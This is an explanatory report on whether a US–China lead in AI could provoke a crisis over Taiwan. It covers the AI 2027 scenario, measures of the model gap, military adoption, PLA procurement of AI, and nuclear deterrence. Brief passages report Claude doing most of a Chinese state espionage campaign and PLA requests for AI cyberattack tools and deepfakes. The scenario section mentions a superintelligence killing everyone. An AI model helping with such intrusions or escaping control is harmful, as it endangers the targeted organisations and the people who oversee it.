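# Military and security consequences of a lead in AI, and the risk of a crisis over Taiwan

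## What is being forecast, and why does Taiwan come into it?

Some researchers who forecast AI development expect AI to become a source of military power, and so a possible cause of conflict between the United States and China, which make the best systems. They argue that if one country got far enough ahead, the other would have reason to steal or sabotage its technology, or to threaten or use force. Taiwan comes into these forecasts because a company there makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and because China claims the island as its territory.

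The most concrete version of the forecast is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that five authors published in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Another author, Eli Lifland, has a strong record in forecasting competitions. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

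### The story

The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI models. American export controls, which restrict sales of these chips and the machines that make them, keep it from buying more. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Beijing pools the research of its AI companies and builds a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station. Some party officials are already wondering whether to blockade or invade Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips.

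In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's unreleased model, Agent-2, in February 2027. They copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which gives them the model itself. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy roughly 4% of a three-terabyte file from each, and finish in under two hours. A monitoring program detects the traffic, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in return. These do little damage because China has by then moved 40% of its compute into the new site and cut the site's outside connections. Then "both sides signal seriousness by repositioning military assets around Taiwan". AI 2027 gives this move only half a sentence and doesn't specify which forces are involved or how each government interprets the other's action.

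By August 2027 AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research, and officials in Washington wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent unable to defend itself. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres as a last resort if the American lead is threatened. China is now only two months behind, but it has 10% of the world's compute while American companies have 70%, and its leaders expect the gap to grow. Doves in Beijing propose another theft, while hawks urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

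The story then splits into two endings. In one, a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at mental work, kills everyone. In the other, a small committee controls the American superintelligence, and the United States makes a deal with the Chinese one. The short version of AI 2027 warns that such a race ends in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", but a war over Taiwan doesn't decide either ending. The scenario forecasts pressure towards a crisis there, with hawks arguing for an invasion, but it doesn't forecast the invasion itself.

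Taiwan also serves two purposes in the plot. In February it is a place to show resolve, presumably because American and Chinese forces already operate close to each other there. In August it is a target because of its chip factories. A government might use Taiwan in one of these ways without considering the other, and evidence for one mechanism is weak evidence for the other. The United States, which is in the lead, also does much of the escalating, through the failed cyberattacks and the plan to bomb data centres.

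### How firmly the authors hold to it

Nobody involved presents the scenario as a prediction that these events will happen in this order. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something definite to examine, even if any particular detail is improbable. The scenario includes a warning that the part set after 2026 is much less grounded than the part up to the end of that year.

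The forecast dates have also moved, first later and then earlier. The year 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work), not the year by which they gave it even odds. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's even-odds date moved from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030 by January 2026, while Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved a milestone that comes before AGI from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would sooner lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. By mid-2026, AI Futures Project had moved its dates slightly earlier again, and it estimated that events were running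 at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The updated dates assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing it down.

A delay of a few years does not affect the reasoning about rivalry, but it could change the conditions, since chip factories, stockpiles and leaders may be different in 2030 than in 2027.

### Six claims in one

The forecast joins together several claims that can be true or false separately:

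1. A lead exists: one country's best AI is measurably ahead of its rival's.
2. The lead has military value. At the extreme it would give a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position.
3. The rival believes this.
4. The rival reacts with more than extra spending on its own AI. It might spy, sabotage, threaten, or launch a *preventive attack*, which aims to stop an opponent becoming stronger later. (A *pre-emptive* attack answers one that seems imminent.)
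5. The reaction reaches Taiwan, and does not stay within computer networks, data centres and trade rules.
6. The confrontation there escalates to a blockade or to fighting.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. For illustration, if each of the six links had a 70% chance, the chain would have a chance of 0.7⁶, or about 12%. At 90% a link, it would be about 53%. So a reader can find every link plausible and still think the outcome unlikely.

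That calculation covers only one route to a crisis. China and the United States could fight over Taiwan for reasons unconnected with AI. The third claim can also hold when the first two are false, because a government that wrongly thinks it is about to be overpowered has the same motive to act as one that is right.

Beliefs about who is ahead in AI don't always match test results. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that American anxiety about losing the race depends more on perceived threats, such as China's electricity supply or its pool of engineers, than on test results, which have kept showing China behind. This is evidence about Washington, but the forecast depends more on what Beijing believes, and American opinion is a poor guide to that.

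### How large is the lead?

The first claim is the easiest to check, although the answer varies a good deal depending on whether analysts measure the lead in test scores, months, compute or adoption.

American and Chinese models score almost the same on some tests. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9% in May. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 83.4 for the best from the American company Anthropic. Strong models score close together near the top of a test marked out of 100, so a small percentage gap can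 hide a real difference in ability. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

Another index gives very different results. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese one at 47. In September, the same company's index had shown a three-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model from any country, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Open-weight models, which include many of the strongest Chinese ones, have weights that anyone can download. Between the two reports, Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests and American companies released several stronger models. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the wider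 gap.

Forecasters usually prefer to measure the lead in months, counting from when the leader's best model reached the level that the follower's best model has reached now. The research group Epoch AI does this with a scale that combines many benchmarks, described in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A change in the latest few months has little effect on an average taken over years.

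More recent estimates disagree even on the direction of travel:

- An American government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, with the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap at the time.
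- Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, against six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months in September, judging by the length of task that a model can complete. Epoch AI got an average of four months for 2026 on its own scale. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, and so stand in only roughly for China and the United States.
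- In hacking and cyber defence the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that result in October. Ahmed's article, which warns that the general gap could reach nine months, treats this cyber figure as if it covered AI as a whole.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the gap is calculated. Scores rise in jumps as companies release models, and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst therefore has to compare a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and measure the gap between the curves. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the curves because the other methods overstate or understate the delay.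 Converting points into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its scale, but AI Futures Project puts the frontier's rise at 15 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take more than six months.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Together, the estimates support an American lead of between four and nine months at the end of 2026, but they do not show whether it is growing.

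How much progress a one-month lead represents also depends on how fast AI is advancing. In AI 2027, China is two months behind in August 2027, a shorter gap in calendar time than today's. By then OpenBrain's AI systems have sped up its algorithmic progress by a factor that rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so those two months equal somewhere between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. A lead this short is cause for fear in the scenario because of that acceleration, and would matter much less without it.

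Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China's share is close to its share in the scenario. A count by location leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips are hard to trace. Still, a ratio of seven to one is large compared with the lag of some months between Chinese and American models. One explanation for the smaller gap in models is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The Korea Times reports that American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of doing this on a large scale. If they are right, China's performance depends partly on learning from American models, and catching up that way would be much easier than overtaking.

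Countries rank differently again on adoption, meaning how widely people and institutions use AI. In Stanford's figures for civilian use, the United States ranked 24th in the world at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore. The Cipher Brief (2026) cited these figures in an article arguing that armed forces take years to absorb what a laboratory can do today. Seven of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI, were Chinese-built.

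All these comparisons are limited to models that companies let outsiders test. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that unreleased Chinese models could make the true gap smaller or larger than it looks. American companies also hold models back. Each government therefore knows more about its own side's best systems than about its rival's, and has to guess at the gap between them.

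### Taiwan in brief

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, separated from China by a strait roughly 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Its official name is the Republic of China, the state that governed the mainland until the Communists won the civil war in 1949 and its leaders withdrew to the island.

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, though the People's Republic has never ruled it. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification, but its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out, and Beijing judges when that has happened. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, who took office in 2024, has held that the Republic of China and the People's Republic are not subordinate to each other. On this view, Taiwan is already sovereign and does not need to declare independence. The main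 opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants warmer relations with Beijing.

The United States switched its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and its diplomats chose that word because it stops short of agreement. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, passed the same year, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but the act does not commit it to fight. Analysts call this *strategic ambiguity*. Beijing has to allow for American intervention, and Taipei cannot count on it if it declares independence. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time officials said that the policy had not changed. In a crisis, Beijing, Taipei and Washington itself would therefore all be acting partly on guesses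 about what the United States would do.

Reports of military activity near Taiwan mention two boundaries, neither of which is a border. The *median line* runs down the middle of the strait. An American general drew it in the 1950s to keep the two air forces apart, and no treaty gives it legal force. Chinese pilots seldom crossed it for decades. Beijing denied in 2020 that the line existed, and aircraft of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have crossed it routinely since August 2022. The *air defence identification zone* is a much larger area in which Taiwan asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. Most of it lies over international waters, though it formally includes part of the Chinese mainland. Territorial airspace ends 12 nautical miles from the coast, so a Chinese aircraft can enter the zone while still far from Taiwan's airspace.

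TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia, the American firm whose processors train most leading AI models, has no chip factories and relies on TSMC to make its processors. The American advantage in compute therefore depends heavily on plants in Taiwan, which is within range of Chinese missiles and which the United States has not promised to defend.

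## Does a lead in AI make a country stronger in war?

American companies' AI models are four to nine months ahead of Chinese companies' models. This lead helps American forces only if they can put those models to use before the PLA does the same with slightly weaker ones. On present evidence, a lead of that length helps little in most kinds of fighting. It may help more in cyber operations and weapons research, and people who expect AI to decide wars are mostly thinking of research.

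### From a model to the battlefield

Armed forces first need permission to use a model, even when a company in their own country built it. Anthropic was the first developer to put a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on classified American networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never put on an American firm, and Anthropic sued, as The Cipher Brief reports. A dispute like this can deprive a country's forces of much of its lead if they can't use the best model.

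The model must then run on computers that are secure enough for secret work and still function in a war. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud, so nobody can build its models into weapons, sensors or field equipment. An enemy would try to cut the connection early. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, an early-stage project to develop AI that keeps working when communications fail. A smaller open-weight model can run on a laptop or in a vehicle without a connection, but the other side can download the same model, so the lead could disappear close to the fighting, where connections are worst.

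Connecting the model to sensors and weapons takes longer. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap takes clean data, legal authority, a record of what the system did, a person who answers for the result, and links to older equipment that wasn't designed for them. Engineers must repeat much of this work for each type of ship, radar or command post.

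Governments also have to buy the technology. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, on the principle that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. According to The Cipher Brief, the budget did not reflect this. Replicator, an earlier programme, gives some idea of the usual pace. The Pentagon announced in August 2023 that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but press reports put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds.

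Finally, people have to learn to use the system, and commanders have to change their plans to take advantage of it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks this matters more than the technology. He compared armed forces to someone with a feast on the table and a jaw wired shut. His remark appears in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials. Many of the others interviewed for it also regarded adoption as the decisive factor.

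Some of these steps can overlap. Once an armed force has approved the computers, connected the sensors and trained the staff, it can replace the model far more quickly than it installed the first one.

### Five ways AI could matter in a war

AI could add to military power through cyber operations, targeting, planning, cheap autonomous weapons and weapons research, but the evidence for each is very uneven. Much of the evidence on China comes from public notices in which PLA units ask companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of these notices. They show what PLA units wanted, but usually not what they received.

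A better AI model makes a difference soonest in cyber operations, because attackers can use it the day they get it, without waiting for a new ship or aircraft. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude for 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had breached a few of them. Claude is an American product, so in this case the American lead helped China. The PLA also wants its own tools of this kind. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) reports that in March 2025 a PLA unit in Anhui province asked for a practice network for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek's models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

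A leading model is projected to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, but defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first. Intruders also need access to the right network, which can take years of quiet preparation whatever software they have. A target can also disconnect, as China does in AI 2027. A seven-month lead probably helps more in cyber operations than in any other current operations, though the advantage from any one flaw ends when the other side fixes it.

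Armed forces have fielded more AI for intelligence and targeting than for any other purpose. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, striking, and assessing the damage. AI helps mainly with the first three. The United States has the Maven Smart System, Israel has Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine has Delta. Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. In a 2024 study, Probasco described how an American army corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting staff of more than 2,000.

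That large gain took years to arrive, and the kind of lead that Epoch AI measures contributed little to it. Such systems depend largely on image recognition and merging data from many sensors, and a country can be good at both without the best general-purpose model. Newer models do help with the reading. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that the PLA and Chinese defence firms have very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work.

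AI could speed up military planning. Software could assemble a picture of the situation, propose options and allocate forces while a human staff would still be collecting reports. American forces already use AI in intelligence and planning, largely on platforms from companies such as Palantir. The PLA has requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In other requests, it sought software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a special reason to want such tools, because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement.

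Faster planning may not produce faster action. In the PLA, a military commander shares authority with a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, expect this arrangement to slow decisions and discourage initiative in wartime. If software produces a plan in one minute and the two officers then disagree about it for an hour, a better model would do little to speed up the decision.

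Cheap autonomous weapons depend on factories at least as much as on software. AI lets a drone navigate and find its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and Ukraine has shown that this works in battle. According to The Decoder, China made uncrewed systems the centrepiece of its military parade in September 2025, including underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The PLA has also asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command clusters of uncrewed vehicles. Swarms are projected to be large enough to exhaust the defender's missiles. China is the world's dominant maker of commercial drones, so it could well lead in these weapons even with the second-best AI models.

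Ukraine's experience with drones is hard to apply to Taiwan. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, argues in Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* that many of the drones that succeeded in Ukraine would be irrelevant unless large numbers of Chinese troops were already fighting on the island, presumably because those drones lack the range. He adds that China has developed many long-range military drones.

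Faster weapons research has the least evidence behind it and the largest possible effect. Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, scientists would have made as much progress as they would have in a century at the old rate. The US Navy would still be bringing its new class of missile submarines into service, but the science of detecting them would already be 50 years ahead of the level once expected for the date the last one retires.

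The tenfold figure is an assumption, chosen to show how badly military planning would cope. Faster science wouldn't by itself make factories and sea trials ten times faster, so a country could know how to build a sensor before it had thousands of them on the seabed. The PLA's requests so far have been modest. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips, so a shortage that slows China's AI companies may not prevent a PLA laboratory from doing work on this scale.

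### Does the inventor win, or the adopter?

Some writers expect the country that invents the best AI to win because they expect AI to improve extremely fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. In the scenario AI 2027, officials worry that a six-month lead might be enough. On this view, armed forces wouldn't need to absorb the technology in the usual way, because the AI would design the weapons and much of the organisation needed to use them.

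In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. Rich, established powers can afford expensive innovations, but they do worse when an innovation upsets careers, training and doctrine, and then a newcomer can overtake the inventor. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using it more effectively. Horowitz has also argued that military uses of AI that grow out of commercial technology will spread quickly and give the first user only a short advantage.

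Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, looks at whole economies. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change many industries over decades. He finds that the countries that gained most were those that spread a technology widely and had many ordinary engineers able to use it, though they often hadn't made the breakthroughs themselves. Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in 2023, using electricity as their model for AI. They expect AI's military effects to be broad and slow, and to favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

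Horowitz and Ding both doubt that the inventor of a technology will automatically win, but their theories could favour different countries. Horowitz's theory looks bad for the PLA if Jones and colleagues are right about its command system. Under Ding's theory, China's prospects depend on how good it is at spreading technology, which is disputed. Ding has argued that China is weaker at this than at research. Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* that Beijing has staked its strategy on spreading AI. She cites a test in which a DeepSeek model cost three cents a task, compared with $3.16 for an Anthropic model. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes a Chinese policy debate about industrial uses of AI, while the American debate is sometimes about a race to AGI. Cheap models and official enthusiasm make adoption easier, but they don't prove that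 it has happened.

The answer depends partly on whether military value keeps rising as models improve. Estes thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. That seems right for recognising a tank in a photograph, but it is much less obvious for finding unknown software flaws or inventing a new sensor, where a slightly better model may do something a weaker one can't.

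### A seven-month lead, worked through

Suppose an American company finishes a model with a militarily useful ability, and a Chinese company matches it seven months later, the average gap since 2023 according to Epoch AI. Each country's military then needs time to field the ability. The American military's lead is those seven months, plus the Chinese fielding time, minus the American fielding time. The fielding times below are invented for illustration.

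| Case | American fielding time | Chinese fielding time | American position in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally slow | 36 months | 36 months | 7 months ahead |
| China adopts faster | 36 months | 24 months | 5 months behind |
| AI cuts both times by two-thirds | 12 months | 8 months | 3 months ahead |
| AI cuts only the American time | 12 months | 24 months | 19 months ahead |

Slow adoption doesn't erase a lead by itself. If both sides take three years, the United States still gets there seven months earlier, though with an older model. The lead disappears if a rival adopts AI more than seven months faster. That is only about a fifth of a three-year cycle, so the rival wouldn't need to be exceptionally good at adoption.

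Shorter fielding cycles help the country that invents first. In the second case, China fields the system a year faster, which more than offsets the seven-month US lead. If AI shortened both countries' cycles by the same proportion, China's one-year advantage would shrink too, and the United States would be ahead again once the cycles were a little over 40% shorter. In the last case, the better AI speeds up its own adoption, which is what people who believe in a decisive lead have in mind. That advantage would last only until China's AI could do the same for the PLA.

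If weapons improved as fast as algorithms do in AI 2027, three months would bring several years of normal progress. But it is unclear how much of the process of developing and fielding weapons AI can shorten. It can write the code that joins a radar to a command system, and run simulated tests. It has less effect on the time needed to build hardware, train a crew at sea or get a budget through a legislature, so a country that needs new ships to exploit its AI will still have to wait for them.

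The arithmetic also leaves out the size of the advantage. A three-month lead matters only if a war happens in those three months, or if the system is so effective that its owner can coerce others by threatening to use it.

### What the PLA is asking for

The best public evidence on the Chinese military's adoption of AI is CSET's set of more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger collection, and the model also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese text. They cover command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly leave robots, satellites and chips for later work.

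They found requests in every domain of warfare. PLA units repeatedly wanted help detecting ships and submarines, including software to recognise underwater targets from sonar, predict water temperatures that affect sonar, and improve torpedo homing. They also repeatedly wanted help tracking satellites and interfering with their signals. Both are areas of American strength. Other units wanted a library for producing deepfakes from material in at least ten languages, and software to map how opinions spread through online communities.

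Much of the list is mundane. One request for base security covered more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and about 130 pairs of translation glasses. Several units wanted software to catch people gambling on their phones.

Budgets were small and deadlines short, often three to six months. These deadlines are for suppliers to deliver, often for what look like trials, and combat units may never use the result of even a successful trial, so the figures can't serve as China's fielding time in the table above. They do suggest that the PLA is willing to try many things quickly. But many of the notices barred companies less than three years old, which excludes some of the most inventive suppliers.

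The study includes no classified documents, and the most important programmes are probably classified. The notices were meant partly for companies that don't normally work with the PLA, so they may over-represent what its usual suppliers do badly. CSET counted anything that might support AI, including data collection, and could not always tell whether a request for an "algorithm" involved AI. The Chinese word for "target" can also refer to ordinary object detection. The documents are no longer online and CSET withholds the references, so outsiders can't easily check its readings. Above all, the study does not show which projects worked or which ones the PLA adopted.

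It also stops just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. McFaul and Bresnick used later documents and found that the PLA had requested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools in six months of 2025. A Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025) covered the same subject, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders. The Wire China reports a separate analysis of more than 3,800 military tenders, in which PLA units and academies requested specific advanced chips 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for two Nvidia models now under export controls.

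All this shows that the PLA has strong demand for AI and draws directly on China's civilian AI companies. Qian's warning that Americans tend to mistake China's AI ambitions for achievements applies here too. There are also problems on the supply side. In February 2026 the PLA banned a 266-person IT company from military contracts for a year for falsifying its bid, an offence that *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes as fairly common in PLA procurement. Jones and colleagues describe similar problems throughout the force, including defective weapons, invented maintenance records and false training certificates. Targeting software that relies on such records would inherit their errors.

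Their study also lists engaging unplanned targets quickly among the PLA's main weaknesses, and many of the AI requests are meant to fix this problem. The requests could therefore be a sign of growing strength or of a weakness the PLA has not yet overcome, and the documents don't show which.

### Taiwan's slow start

A country can invent or make a technology without its armed forces adopting it. Taiwan produces the most advanced chips, but its military has barely begun to use the AI that runs on them.

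Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, read everything on AI that Taiwan's military journals and the defence ministry's think tank had openly published in Mandarin since 2023. They found nearly 50 articles, compared with nearly 90 on uncrewed systems. Only about a third of the AI articles discussed Taiwan's own difficulties. These articles describe military services that develop AI separately, without common technical standards, and a ministry that lacks cloud storage and computing capacity. They also describe the ministry's data as scarce, uneven and scattered among units that don't share them.

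Taiwan's security concerns make it harder for its military to use AI. The military keeps its networks physically separate from others, which is sensible because Chinese intelligence constantly targets the country, but AI systems need frequent updates and wide access to data. Fear of spies also weakens cooperation between the armed forces and private companies. The military has few people to spare for training, since it has filled only around 80% of its posts and many of its soldiers are busy responding to Chinese activity around the island.

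The ministry has set up a Defense Innovation Office and an AI office since 2024, and the AI office is speeding up purchases for image recognition and cyber defence. But the government got only NT$780 billion of the NT$1.25 trillion it requested for a special defence budget, a little over 60%, and most of the home-grown programmes were left out. These figures come from a report by an American congressional commission, which NOWnews' *美國會報告示警！北京把九合一當「試金石」若失算恐升級封鎖台灣* summarised in November 2026. The commission also counted nearly $30 billion of American arms that Washington had approved but not delivered by August. Late deliveries and unfunded drones would probably hurt Taiwan more in the next few years than the lack of a good language model.

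American forces would also be affected if they came to help. Chao and Bresnick argue that the two militaries could not easily share data or connect their AI tools, so some of the American advantage would not extend to Taiwan's networks.

### The conventional balance

AI would change a balance of forces that specialists already disagree about. In 2026, Brookings, a think tank in Washington, asked three of them about it.

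Culver thinks the answer depends on where the fighting is. Worldwide, the United States has better submarines, aircraft carriers, alliances and transport. Near Taiwan, China's missiles can reach every American base from Okinawa to beyond Guam, and the United States has protected almost none of those bases against precision weapons. He thinks Chinese anti-ship missiles will remain the best in the world until new American ones arrive in the 2030s. He expects China to run out of munitions later than the United States in a long war, because its factories can make more.

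Bruce Jones, a Brookings scholar, is the most pessimistic about American prospects in a fight close to China. He thinks China has the advantage in surface naval warfare and air defence inside the first island chain, the line from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. He sees two remaining American advantages, under the sea and in space, and thinks a submarine campaign could open the way for other forces. But it would also require sustained strikes on the Chinese mainland, with a serious risk of escalation.

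Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, believes that such accounts understate American strength. He says China is "not even close to parity" overall, and lists American leads in combat experience, air campaigns, stealth, special operations and other fields. China's navy has more ships than the American navy but about half the tonnage. Even so, he has concluded that the outcome of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan is too close to call. His list describes general military quality, while Culver and Bruce Jones give more weight to distance and numbers, so much of their disagreement is about which of these would matter in the western Pacific.

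Recent reports support parts of each view. A Washington consultancy estimates that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) reports that the Pentagon credits China with the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre, and with a conventional missile that can reach Alaska and Hawaii. But Culver notes that Xi Jinping has dismissed at least 53% of the PLA's three- and four-star officers since 2024, and outsiders do not know how this has affected the force.

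AI hardly comes up in the Brookings exchange. Bruce Jones mentions it once, as an aid to Chinese cyberattacks on satellites, and none of the three participants counts better models as an American advantage. They may be underrating AI, since their expertise is in existing forces. All three agree that the United States leads under the sea, and Jones and colleagues call submarine warfare the Chinese navy's Achilles heel. That lead depends on American submarines being hard to find, so AI that made them easy to find would change the balance near Taiwan more than faster planning tools would. The PLA has been asking suppliers for such AI since at least 2023.

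## Could a lead in AI cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent?

The submarines that would fight near Taiwan carry torpedoes and conventional missiles, but other submarines carry nuclear missiles. A country that could find all of a rival's nuclear-armed submarines would gain much more than an advantage in the western Pacific, because they are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. That makes them the best guarantee of a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

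### What a deterrent protects

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much a nuclear deterrent can protect a weak country. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous, and the United States hasn't forced it to disarm despite having thousands more warheads.

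Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a nuclear-armed state can hit its enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar point about Russia on the podcast 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters that Russia considers vital.

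If its nuclear deterrent holds, China could lose influence, markets and perhaps a conventional battle by falling behind in AI, but the government in Beijing wouldn't face invasion. Taiwan is a less clear case, because a threat to use nuclear weapons is easier to believe when the homeland is at stake than when a fleet is. Fearon allows that better AI might help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, but he lists Taiwan among the places that governments might care about enough to accept a risk of nuclear war.

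### The case for a decisive advantage

People who expect AI to overturn this order speak of a *decisive strategic advantage*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that can disarm every rival cheaply and at little risk to itself. After that, it can stop all other AI programmes and keep its position permanently. This argument assumes that the leader can control its own AI, which many researchers doubt.

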